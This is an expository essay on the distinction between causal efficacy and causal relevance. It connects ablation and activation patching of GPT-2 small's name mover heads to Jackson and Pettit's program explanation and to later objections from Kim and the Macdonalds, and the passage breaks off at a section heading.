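# Causal efficacy and causal relevance of components in computational explanation

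## What ablation and patching measure

A part or property of a system is causally efficacious if it helps produce an effect. It is causally relevant if a causal explanation of the effect may properly cite it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued that a property can be relevant without being efficacious. A related problem has since arisen in mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines and alters the internal parts of neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. When researchers remove a part of a network and find that the output stays much the same, they have to decide whether the part was a cause of that output.

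In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is given the words "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Three of its internal parts, called name mover heads, are active at the end of the sentence, and their output raises the score of "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. The margin between the right name and the wrong one, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because other heads made up most of the loss. This complicates the question of whether the three heads helped cause the answer, since they contributed to it while they were in place but it hardly depended on them.

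### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and carries one running vector per token position up through a stack of layers. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes them as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the bookkeeping, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization:

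h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention block has added its output but before the MLP has. Applying the equation from the bottom layer to the top gives the final stream as the sum of the input tokens' vectors and the outputs of all the blocks.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the tokens in view, taking a weighted mix of the information at their positions, and adding the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An MLP works on each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "neuron" for any single number in a component's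 output vector. Since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, researchers also intervene on directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A component is any part of the system on which someone can intervene, including all of those described here.

After the last layer, the network converts the final stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A margin of 2.57 therefore makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John".

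Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can take the term that one head wrote and estimate its direct effect on the logit of "Mary". Removing the head takes that term out of the sum, but it also changes the input of every later component that reads from the stream, and those components may then add different terms. These later changes cause most of the difficulty in interpreting ablation results.

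### Explaining an output by a computation

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that describing a language model in full as an enormous composite function would be useless for explaining why it behaves a certain way in a particular context. A computational explanation is more selective and accounts for an output by the steps and variables of a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat it as a causal explanation whose causal structure comes from a computational model. The computational model lists some variables and gives, for each, a function that determines its value from the values of others. It can therefore be used to work out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value. Some philosophers deny that computational explanation is causal,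 and Geiger and colleagues name Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, among them. Ablation and patching experiments presuppose the causal reading, since an experimenter who overwrites an activation is setting a variable and observing what follows.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, produced what is still the stock example of such an explanation in a language model. Their task is indirect object identification. Each sentence introduces two names, repeats one of them as the giver of some object, and breaks off where the recipient's name is due. Three steps are enough to solve it:

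1. Find the names that have occurred (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues matched these steps to groups of attention heads, 26 in total. Some heads detect that a token has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The evidence for this copying is fairly direct. Name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending perfectly to a name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

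The score for the task is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, with the right name ahead in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability was only 49%, but many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to", and the logit difference excludes those words. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other scores because a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on it, so it isolates the choice between the names from whether a name comes next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so it reflects partial contributions that a right-or-wrong score would miss. However, the difference can grow simply because the wrong name's logit fell, so they advise looking at the two logits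 separately as well.

### Ablation

Ablating a component means running the network with the component's value replaced by one that carries no information about the current input. Let M(x) be the value of component M on input x. Zero ablation replaces M(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of M over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with M(x′), where x′ is an unrelated input drawn at random.

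The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation measures. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and used means instead. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on which set is used. In every sentence of the naming task, some name occurs twice. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over those sentences, the mean would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and a head that signals repetition would have kept part of its effect. Instead, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Resampling has the advantage of inserting a value that the component actually takes on some input, though that value comes from another sentence.

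Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can harm performance. The replacement deletes information that later components needed. It can also cause what they call spoofing, in which the network processes the input as though it were a different one, or later components receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of a measured effect is due to spoofing, they searched for the constant value that harms the network least. On the naming task, for the median component, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. All four replacements delete the same information, so the extra loss under the three usual methods is due to spoofing, which accounts for most of the effect they measure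 for a typical component.

A large ablation effect is thus a poor measure of how much a component was contributing. Null results are less prone to this error. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact network's own predictions, and the best constant is the one that minimizes average loss, so it never does worse on average than the other replacements. If mean ablation barely raises this loss, the best constant barely raises it too, and spoofing has not hidden a loss.

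### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component was carrying. Activation patching is more targeted, because the experimenter picks a second input that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its stored value, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so components that deal only with those shared features have similar values in both runs, and swapping them does little. If the Louvre prompt were replaced with the Colosseum prompt in Italian, the same procedure would pick out the components that track language.

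Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts a value from the altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt, and denoising puts a value from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects as follows:

Noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

The normal prompt is a, and the altered one is a′. M is the component or set of components under study, and M(a) is its value when the network processes a. Y is the score. Its first argument is the prompt the network runs on, and its second is the value at which the experimenter holds M during that run, while everything downstream of M recomputes as usual. In the naming task, a would be the sentence about Mary and John, a′ the same sentence with three unrelated names, M the three name mover heads, and Y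 the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Y(a, M(a)) is then the score on the ordinary run, since M has the value it would have had anyway. Y(a, M(a′)) is the score on the same sentence when the heads have the value they would have had for the unrelated names. If the difference is large, the network needed the heads' normal value to keep its score, so noising tests necessity. The denoising effect compares two runs on the altered sentence. Y(a′, M(a′)) is the score on the untouched run, which should be near zero because neither Mary nor John occurs in the sentence. Y(a′, M(a)) is the score after the experimenter restores the heads alone. If the difference is large, restoring them was enough to bring back at least part of the behaviour, so denoising tests sufficiency.

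Noising and denoising can disagree completely, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. Suppose the score is 1 if either of two components, A or B, carries the right information, and 0 otherwise. Both carry it on the normal prompt and neither does on the altered one. Noising A lowers the score by 1 − 1 = 0, because B still carries the information, while denoising A raises it by 1 − 0 = 1. In the second circuit, the score is 1 only if both A and B carry the information. Noising A then lowers the score by 1 − 0 = 1, and denoising it raises the score by 0 − 0 = 0. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would miss A in one of the two circuits, although A is connected to the output in both.

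In denoising, the stored value of a late component already reflects the effects of the earlier components that feed it, so restoring the late component alone may recover the whole behaviour. The earlier components can then seem to contribute nothing when the experimenter tests them one at a time.

Researchers often put denoising results on a common scale. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) divides the denoising effect by the full gap between the normal and altered runs and limits the result to between 0 (the patch recovered nothing) and 1 (it recovered everything). Asiaee also insists that any such figure is an average over a particular population of inputs and interventions, and that a claim about a component is incomplete until it specifies both. For example, a head might show no effect when only the names are changed but a large effect when the word order is changed.

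### Production, difference and explanation

In the case of the three name mover heads, "did they cause the answer?" runs together questions that the experiments answer separately.

It seems clear that the three heads helped produce "Mary". They attended to the name and copied it. Wang and colleagues also measured their direct effects, using a variant of patching that alters only what a head sends to the output without passing through any other attention head. Of all the heads in the network, these three had the largest positive direct effects on the score.

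The output would hardly have differed without the heads. The margin changed by about 11% in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, and by 5% in the one by Wang and colleagues, who used a different ablation and a different baseline. The answer also depends on what replaces the heads and on whether the rest of the network is free to adjust. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research tends to assume that this test settles whether a component helped produce the output. The research adopts a counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect would not have occurred without its cause, and so it systematically misses causes that have substitutes. David Lewis, who gave that theory its modern form, held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

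Whether citing the heads explains the output depends on what someone wants explained. The three-step algorithm explains why the network produced "Mary" and not "John" without mentioning any particular head, and this explanation still largely holds after the ablation, when other heads do most of the copying. But an account of how this run of the network arrived at "Mary" would be wrong if it left out the name movers. Jackson and Pettit's argument bears on explanation in this sense, but it does not carry over directly because it concerns properties at different levels. A step in an algorithm and the heads that carry it out are related in that way, whereas the name movers and their substitutes are at the same level, and each can do the other's work.

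## Jackson and Pettit's argument that an inefficacious property can be relevant

Jackson and Pettit arrived at the distinction between relevance and efficacy through a puzzle about thoughts. Many philosophers of mind in the 1980s were functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn makes the sufferer wince and pull away. In humans, some brain state plays that role. Since brain states can move muscles, functionalism seemed to explain how mental states cause behaviour.

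The content of thoughts made this harder. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth can be alike in every internal respect that matters to their behaviour, yet her beliefs are about water and her double's are about the other liquid. Philosophers call such content broad because it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose the woman reaches for a glass because she believes it contains water. Events in her brain, nerves and muscles move her arm, and events of the same kind move her double's arm. It is hard to see how the fact that her belief is about water also helps to move her arm. Still, "she believed it was water" seems a good causal explanation of why she reached.

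Jackson and Pettit's *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988) examines what broad content implies for functionalism. As Demeter (2002) recounts in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, they answered the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of property that a causal explanation can cite. The woman's having a belief about water is causally relevant to her reaching but not efficacious in producing it. Its presence ensures that there is some other property that produces the reaching. They applied the distinction to mental properties more generally in *Causation in the Philosophy of Mind* (1990). In *Program Explanation: A General Perspective*, also published in 1990, they argued for it independently of the mind, using examples of glasses, pegs and flasks.

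### Four assumptions that cannot all be true

Causes have many properties, most of which have nothing to do with their effects. Fred Dretske, another philosopher of mind, gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound and would have broken if the words had meant nothing. So it is not enough to know that the singing caused the breaking. There is a further question about which of its properties mattered, and this is the question that Jackson and Pettit address. Their argument needs three background assumptions:

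1. A causal explanation must direct us to a causally relevant property of whatever it cites as the cause.
2. Everyday life and the special sciences (those other than basic physics, such as biology, psychology and economics) supply many causal explanations, and the properties they cite are distinct from the properties of basic physics.
3. One way for a property to be causally relevant is to be causally efficacious. The effect then occurs at least partly in virtue of the property's being instantiated: an instance of the property helps to produce the effect, and does so because it is an instance of that property.

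The pitch of the soprano's note is efficacious in this sense and the meaning of her words is not. Most cases are less obvious, and for those Jackson and Pettit offer a test. A property F is not efficacious in producing an effect e if there is a distinct property G that meets three conditions together:

- F is efficacious in producing e only if G is.
- The instances of F and G are not sequential causes, in which one helps to produce the other and so leads to e.
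- They are not coordinate causes, which combine to produce e.

The test rests on the idea that a property can be efficacious even if its efficacy depends on another's, provided it works through the other or alongside it. The first domino in a row topples the last only if the dominoes in between also push, but its push is still efficacious because it works through theirs. When a car is so heavy that two people have to push it, neither push moves it without the other, but each adds force. If F's efficacy depends on G's but F works neither through G nor alongside it, F has nothing left to contribute. The test gives only a sufficient condition for lacking efficacy, so a property that it does not disqualify may still be inefficacious for some other reason, as the meaning of the soprano's words is.

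Suppose a glass breaks when someone strikes it. "It was fragile" is an ordinary explanation of why it broke. Fragility is a disposition, which an object has by having some property that leads it to break when struck. In this glass, that property is a molecular structure with bonds that give way under a sudden load. The fragility can have helped to produce the breaking only if the structure did. But the fragility did not cause the breaking by causing the structure, and it added nothing to what the bonds contributed. By the test, then, the fragility was not efficacious.

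The result also holds for shapes, which, unlike dispositions, we do not define by their effects. Suppose someone tries to push a square peg through a round hole whose diameter equals the side of the square. The peg does not go through because it is square, and so its corners extend past the rim. What resists the push, however, is the impenetrability of the particular bits of peg and board that press against each other at the corners. Squareness could help to stop the peg only if the impenetrability of those bits did. It does not produce their impenetrability, and it does not press on the board in addition to them.

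In the third case, water in a closed flask reaches boiling point and the flask cracks. The water's temperature seems to be what a scientist would mention, but temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and an average cannot strike the glass. The glass cracks because particular molecules strike it at particular points with enough momentum to break the bonds there. Again, the temperature can be efficacious only if the momentum of those molecules is, and it neither helps to produce that momentum nor combines with it to crack the glass.

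The test also applies to the properties just treated as efficacious. The molecular structure of the glass is a matter of how its atoms hold together, which depends on electrons and nuclei. If the structure meets the three conditions with respect to these lower-level properties, it was not efficacious either. The same goes for a nerve cell's firing, a gene's being switched on, or a rise in interest rates. Every property outside fundamental physics appears to be inefficacious relative to properties at a lower level, and this regress ends, if it ends at all, at the properties of fundamental physics.

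None of this is a problem as long as efficacy is only one way of being relevant. It becomes one on adding a fourth assumption, which comes naturally to most people who think about causation:

4. A property can be causally relevant only by being causally efficacious.

Fragility, squareness and temperature are not efficacious, so by the fourth assumption they are not relevant, and by the first no causal explanation can rest on them. The special sciences would then lose their causal explanations. Biologists and economists would be in the same position as someone who explained the broken glass by what the soprano's words meant. This contradicts the second assumption, that these sciences do explain causally, so the four assumptions cannot all be true. Jackson and Pettit keep the first three and reject the fourth. Jaegwon Kim, in his exclusion argument, draws a different conclusion from a similar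 worry about mental causes.

### Why not call fragility efficacious in a derivative sense

It seems easier to say that fragility is efficacious too, in a derivative sense, because the glass is fragile by having the molecular structure that breaks it. Kim's account of higher-level causation includes a principle of this sort. On Demeter's summary, each instance of a realized property has the same causal powers as its realizer, or a subset of them. Fragility would then inherit its power to break the glass from the molecular structure.

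The first of Jackson and Pettit's two replies is that the structure screens off the fragility. Once we have accounted for everything the structure does, the fragility contributes nothing further, so calling it efficacious credits it with what the structure did. The phrase "screening off" comes from probability theory, where one factor screens off another if, given the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the effect. Probabilities alone would not support Jackson and Pettit's reply. A fragile glass that is hit hard enough is certain or nearly certain to break, and learning its exact structure barely raises that probability, so by that measure fragility screens off the structure just as well. The reply has to be about what produces the breaking. An account of the forces and bonds is complete without fragility, whereas an account that mentions only fragility leaves out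 how the glass came to break.

The other reply is that inherited efficacy would lead to a regress. Fragility is the property of having some property that leads to breaking under a blow. We can define meta-fragility as the property of having some property that itself consists in having a property of that kind. The glass has meta-fragility because it is fragile, just as it is fragile because of its structure. If fragility inherits efficacy from the structure, meta-fragility should inherit efficacy from fragility, and so on without end, so a single broken glass would have infinitely many efficacious properties.

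The regress counts against derivative efficacy without making it contradictory. A defender could accept the infinite series as harmless, since none of its members adds any force to the blow. But calling a property derivatively efficacious would then mean only that it is suitably related to another property that produces the effect. Jackson and Pettit agree that fragility is related in this way, but they argue that this relation differs from helping to produce the breaking and deserves its own description.

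### How a property programs for an effect

They introduce that description with the example of a piece of uranium that emits radiation over some period. We explain the radiation by saying that some of the uranium's atoms were decaying. The decay of particular atoms produced the radiation. By the same test as before, the property of having some decaying atoms did not produce it. That property could have been efficacious only if the decay of those particular atoms was, and it neither brought about their decay nor added to the radiation they gave off. It would be odd, though, to call the property irrelevant, because if some atoms are decaying, there must be particular atoms whose decay gives off radiation, whichever they are. A gram of the common isotope uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, and roughly 12,000 of them decay each second. Nobody could list them, and it would hardly matter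 to the explanation if a different 12,000 had decayed.

A property F programs for an effect e when realizing F ensures, or at least makes it probable, that some property efficacious in producing e is present. Such an F is causally relevant to e even though it is not itself efficacious in producing e. The fourth assumption leaves out this possibility.

Ensuring has to be distinguished from causing, or F would turn out to be efficacious after all. The fact that some atoms are decaying does not cause these particular atoms to decay, because on this occasion their decay is what that fact consists in. Similarly, the squareness of the peg ensures that some part of it will meet some part of the board, though which parts meet depends on how one holds the peg. The fragility of the glass ensures that it has some structure that gives way. The definition has to allow for probability because of cases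 like the flask. A temperature of 100 °C does not strictly guarantee that any molecule will strike a weak point hard enough, since the same average is compatible with many arrangements of individual molecules, but with so many molecules it makes this extremely likely.

Accompanying an efficacious property is also not enough to make a property relevant. The free electrons in a metal ladder make it both opaque and a good conductor of electricity. If a worker dies when the ladder touches a power line, the ladder's conductivity explains the death and its opacity does not. The definition accounts for this difference, because any ladder that conducts well has some property that would let the current through, while an opaque ladder may have no such property, since wooden ladders are opaque too. A programming property is therefore relevant because of what it ensures across the different ways it could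 have been realized, not merely because something efficacious realized it this time.

The same applies to the belief about water. The woman's belief ensures, or makes probable, that she is in some brain state that will move her arm towards the glass, and so it can be relevant to her reaching. The facts that realize her belief are not all inside her. Demeter emphasizes this in arguing that Jackson and Pettit's model is not a version of Kim's. On Kim's picture, the properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, so two people alike in all their parts would have the same thoughts. Jackson and Pettit designed their account for thoughts that two such people need not share. A programming property can therefore be one that an object has partly because of its relations to other things, and its "lower level" may include the object's surroundings as well as its parts.

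### Program and process explanation

A process explanation cites an efficacious property, which is one that was at work in producing the effect. Examples are "these atoms decayed" and "molecules with this much momentum struck the glass here." A program explanation cites a programming property, as in "some atoms were decaying" and "the water was boiling."

Jackson and Pettit argue that a program explanation is more than a stopgap until the process explanation is found. Even someone who knew which molecules had struck the flask, and where, would still have a use for the temperature. Their reason starts from David Lewis's claim in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. This information need not describe any particular cause, so an explanation can say only that the history was of a certain sort. Jackson and Pettit think that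 a program explanation typically adds what they call modal information, which is information about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

The process explanation of the cracked flask is that certain molecules broke certain bonds. Given only that, the crack might have been a fluke, and the flask might have survived if those molecules had been moving a little more slowly. The program explanation shows that it was not a fluke. The water was boiling in a closed flask, so if those molecules had missed, others would very probably have cracked it. In Demeter's terms, the program explanation covers a range of possible situations, any of which could have produced the result, and the process explanation picks out the one that did.

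Each therefore leaves out something that the other supplies. Someone who knew only the temperature could not say where the crack began, and someone who knew only the paths of the molecules that cracked the glass would not know how easily the damage could have been avoided. The second person could get this modal information by also learning about every other molecule in the flask and working out what each would have done, but those molecules had no part in cracking the glass.

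Fragility, the example that launched the argument, is an exception because mentioning it does not add the modal information that makes most program explanations worth having. That information would be that in other situations where the glass was fragile and someone struck it, it would break, even if its structure were different. But anyone who understands the word "fragile" already knows this, because breaking when struck is what the word means. By contrast, it takes some geometry to see that a square peg will not pass through a round hole of that size, and some physics to know what boiling water does to a closed flask. Fragility still programs for the breaking, and mentioning it can still convey something about the actual history, for instance that the glass broke because of what it was like and not because the blow was exceptionally hard.

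The claim that program explanations have their own value matters most in the social sciences, where many theorists have held that a proper explanation of a large-scale trend must describe the individuals involved. Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, describe a widespread assumption that, other things being equal, an explanation is better the more closely it follows the detail of the producing mechanism. They single out the social theorist Jon Elster, who thinks that greater detail has practical advantages and that getting closer to the mechanism is also an improvement in itself. Suppose crime rises in a city after unemployment does. A finer explanation would follow particular people who lost their jobs and turned to theft. It would be closer to how the crimes were produced, but it would not show whether crime would have risen anyway if other people had lost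 their jobs instead. Which explanation is better seems to depend on which of these one wants to know, and this is roughly the ecumenism that Jackson and Pettit defend.

### Efficacy relative to a level

The discussion so far has treated efficacy as absolute, so that a property either produces the effect or does not. On that reading, presumably only the properties of fundamental physics are efficacious. Jackson and Pettit accept that most of the explanations anyone is ever likely to give are then program explanations. The special sciences can still explain causally, since a program explanation is a legitimate causal explanation. But the contrast with process explanation becomes much less useful, because nearly every explanation is a program explanation. Even the molecular structure of the glass, the efficacious property in the first example, would only program for the breaking.

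They therefore also allow a relativized version, citing Pettit and Jackson (1992), *Structural explanation in social theory*. In this version, one chooses a level and treats its properties as the efficacious ones for the purpose at hand. Properties at higher levels may then program for an effect by ensuring that some property at the chosen level is there to produce it. In Demeter's sequence, mental properties count as efficacious in relation to social ones, neurological properties in relation to mental ones, and biochemical properties in relation to neurological ones. An economist can treat people's beliefs and desires as the process by which a tax reduces smoking, and a neuroscientist can treat the same beliefs and desires as programming for what goes on in the brain, without the two disagreeing, because they have chosen different levels.

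The relativized version also works if physics has no bottom level. If there were always a more basic property beneath each property, the absolute test would count none of them as efficacious, and it would be unclear what the programming properties were programming for. If efficacy is relative to a level, the next level down can always supply the process. Demeter counts this as a difference from Kim's model, which Demeter thinks makes no sense without a bottom level, because if every level derived its causal relations from the one below, there would be no genuine causal relations to derive them from.

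Relativizing efficacy, however, gives up the idea that made the original puzzle forceful, which is that efficacy is simply a matter of which property produces the effect. On the relativized version, a property can be efficacious in one explanation and merely programming in another. The ordering of the properties still does not vary with the choice of level. Fragility cannot be the process by which the molecular structure breaks the glass, because having the structure ensures that the glass is fragile in one particular way, whereas being fragile does not determine which structure the glass has. For most purposes, this asymmetry is enough to support the distinction between efficacious and programming properties.

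### Properties and parts

Jackson and Pettit borrow the word "program" from computing only as an analogy. A computer program ensures that the machine will do things that fit a certain description, such as printing a list in alphabetical order, but the electronic circuits alone produce them. The programming property corresponds to the program, and the efficacious property to what happens in the circuits. The argument doesn't depend on computers, and none of the main examples involves one. The account is therefore not a theory of software, and it applies no more directly to neural networks than to physical objects such as pegs.

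Jackson and Pettit's account is about properties, whereas interpretability researchers remove parts, such as attention heads. To apply the account to the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, one has to choose a property of those heads, such as their writing a vector that favours "Mary" into the residual stream, and ask whether it meets the three conditions with respect to the corresponding property of the other heads that can do the same job. It does not, because the name movers' output can help to produce "Mary" whether or not any other head's output does, so their efficacy does not depend on that of their substitutes. Where other heads also favour "Mary" on the same run, all of them add terms to a single sum, which makes them coordinate causes, like two people pushing a car that one could have moved alone. The test therefore gives no reason to deny that a component is efficacious merely because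 another could have replaced it.

A substitute that contributes nothing until someone removes the name movers does not program for the answer on the ordinary run either, because its presence does not ensure that the name movers, or anything else, will be active on that run. A better candidate for a programming property is the network's having some head or other that copies the remaining name to the output. This property is related to the individual heads much as the property of having some decaying atoms is related to the individual atoms, and the network can retain it after the heads that realized it are removed.

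## Objections to program explanation and the difference-making alternative

Jackson and Pettit concede that a belief does not itself move an arm, but argue that it can still be causally relevant. Jaegwon Kim thinks this concession gives up mental causation. His exclusion argument aims to show that mental properties cause nothing unless they are identical with physical ones. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim's remark that the problem needs no elaborate metaphysics and "arises from the very notion of causal explanation".

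The argument targets non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are distinct from physical properties but supervene on them, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Supporters of this view also hold that mental properties are causes. Kim's main premise is the exclusion principle. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies 2009) presents it as the claim that if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it causes that effect. Suppose an intention causes an arm to move. Physicalists accept that the movement also has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the intention supervenes. The principle then implies that the intention does not cause the movement, which contradicts the supposition. Kim allows an exception for genuine overdetermination,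 but it is hard to believe that every deliberate movement has two independent, sufficient causes.

Kim had earlier proposed that mental properties could still stand in a weaker relation to their effects, supervenient causation. As Demeter states it, one thing's having F is a supervenient cause of another's having F* if lower-level properties G and G* fix F and F*, and G and G* are causally connected. Pain would be a supervenient cause of fear, for instance, if the brain state underlying the pain caused the one underlying the fear. All the real causation happens at the lower level. Kim thinks that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from this proposal, and Jackson later agreed. On Kim's view, citing a supervenient cause can tell us about the underlying process, but a causal explanation has to cite an actual cause. Program explanations would then be useful without being causal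 explanations.

### What programming adds to supervenient causation

Kim's comparison leaves out the other ways in which a property could have been realized. Suppose Fred coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor. "Somebody coughed" is a good explanation of the annoyance, although Fred's cough alone caused it. Jackson and Pettit defend the explanation on the grounds that a cough from anyone else would have annoyed the conductor too.

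Now suppose that the conductor detests Fred and would have ignored a cough from anyone else. Somebody still coughed, and Fred's cough still annoyed the conductor, but "somebody coughed" is no longer a good explanation. The conductor was annoyed because it was Fred. In both concerts, Fred's coughing fixes the fact that somebody coughed and causes the brain state that fixes the conductor's annoyance. Somebody's coughing is therefore a supervenient cause of the annoyance in both, but it programs for the annoyance only in the first.

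The same contrast appears when a metal ladder electrocutes a worker. The free electrons that carry the current realize both the ladder's opacity and its conductivity, so both properties are supervenient causes of the death, but only the conductivity programs for it.

Counterfactual theories of causation also have difficulty with the ladder example. According to *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, they may imply that an aluminium ladder's opacity causes the electrocution, because the realizers of opacity overlap with those of conductivity. If the ladder had not been opaque, it would presumably have lacked the free electrons and so would not have conducted electricity. A test based only on what would have happened without the opacity would therefore count it as a cause. The programming condition avoids this result because it also depends on what opacity would have led to if something else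 had realized it.

So programming differs from supervenient causation, but defenders of exclusion can reply that no reading of "programming" establishes the causal relevance of mental properties that do not reduce to physical ones. On the most promising reading, a property programs for an effect when the effect would have been the same however the property was realized. This invariance seems unnecessary for causal relevance, because "somebody coughed" could explain why an adult's cough annoyed a conductor who would have forgiven coughs from children. It also seems insufficient. Any cough from the left-hand seats would have annoyed the conductor in the first concert, so somebody's coughing there programs for the annoyance, although the side of the hall has nothing to do with it.

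The account can handle the case of the forgiving conductor. According to Macdonald and Macdonald's *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007), Pettit requires only, in *The Common Mind*, that most of a property's realizers would generally produce the effect. The case of the left-hand seats is harder for the account to handle, because the definition does not rule out needless detail.

A more basic objection is that once the brain state is present, the intention contributes nothing further to the movement, and facts about other brain states that could have realized it cannot change that. This seems right, but Jackson and Pettit never denied it, since they claim that program explanations are valuable for the modal information they provide. The program account doesn't show that mental properties help to produce behaviour, but it does much better at showing why a causal explanation may cite them.

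Demeter tries to make relevance more robustly causal by treating C as a cause of E if E's chance is higher with C than without it, or ch_C(E) > ch_¬C(E). A mental state and the corresponding neural state can raise the chance of an action by different amounts, because the mental state also depends on the person's surroundings. Demeter concludes that there are two causes and that neither diminishes the other's causal role. But this makes the programming property a cause in its own right, which abandons Jackson and Pettit's starting point. The account also doesn't exclude needless detail, since a cough from the left-hand seats raises the chance of annoyance as much as any other cough.

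### One event with two properties

Macdonald and Macdonald also want to defend non-reductive physicalism, and they think the program account concedes too much to Kim. They find it mysterious that a higher-level property could ensure the presence of a lower-level one without causing it. If having a belief and being in a certain brain state are separate events, the obvious way for one to ensure the other is to cause it. Pettit appeals to evolution, which has shaped creatures so that their beliefs have suitable realizers. The Macdonalds answer that natural selection works through the effects of properties, so this appeal reintroduces causation.

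They propose instead that the believing and the brain's being in that state are a single event that is an instance of two properties. In the same way, a red object doesn't have to do anything further to be coloured. If the event moves the arm, an instance of the mental property moves the arm. Efficacy thus belongs to instances, and a property of the event is relevant if it explains the effect.

Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, accept some odd consequences of this view. A cricket ball that breaks a window at 20 miles per hour is also travelling at less than 30 miles per hour, less than 35, and so on. All of these properties have an efficacious instance, since they share one. Ned Block described an object in which the same free electrons underlie a rise in thermal conductivity and a rise in electrical conductivity. If the thermal rise sets off an explosion,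 the Macdonalds have to say that the instance of the electrical rise was efficacious too.

To exclude such properties, the Macdonalds add that a relevant property must belong to a general pattern connecting it with effects of that type. Travelling at less than 30 miles per hour does not meet this requirement, because a ball travelling at 1 mile per hour also has that property and might leave the window intact. A rise in electrical conductivity does not meet it either, because it is generally connected with shocks and not with this kind of explosion. The pattern need not be a physical law. For example, natural selection accounts for the connection between a chameleon's change of colour and its camouflage, and an exact duplicate without that history could change colour in the same way without engaging in camouflage. They think that reasons and actions likewise belong to a pattern of rationality.

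Their objection about mystery has less force against the simpler examples. Somebody's coughing consists, on this occasion, in Fred's cough, so it is not a further event and nothing has to pass from one to the other. However, this answer brings Jackson and Pettit close to the Macdonalds' view that there is only one instance. The two sides then differ mostly over the meaning of "efficacious". For Jackson and Pettit, a property is efficacious only if the effect occurs because the event is an instance of that property. The Macdonalds drop that requirement for instances, so the ladder's opacity has an efficacious instance whenever its conductivity does. To separate the two properties, they rely on the pattern condition, which, like programming, concerns what happens in other cases.

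In their other, more damaging objection, Macdonald and Macdonald point out that a programming property is itself a cause on several leading theories of causation. One is James Woodward's interventionism. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, summarizes it as the view that two features are causally related if, in some background circumstances, an ideal or "surgical" manipulation of one would change the other. Someone can change whether a glass is fragile or what a person believes, just as they can change the position of a molecule. If interventionism is right, a property can be a cause without producing anything in Jackson and Pettit's sense, and the question becomes which properties make a difference.

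### Difference-making and proportionality

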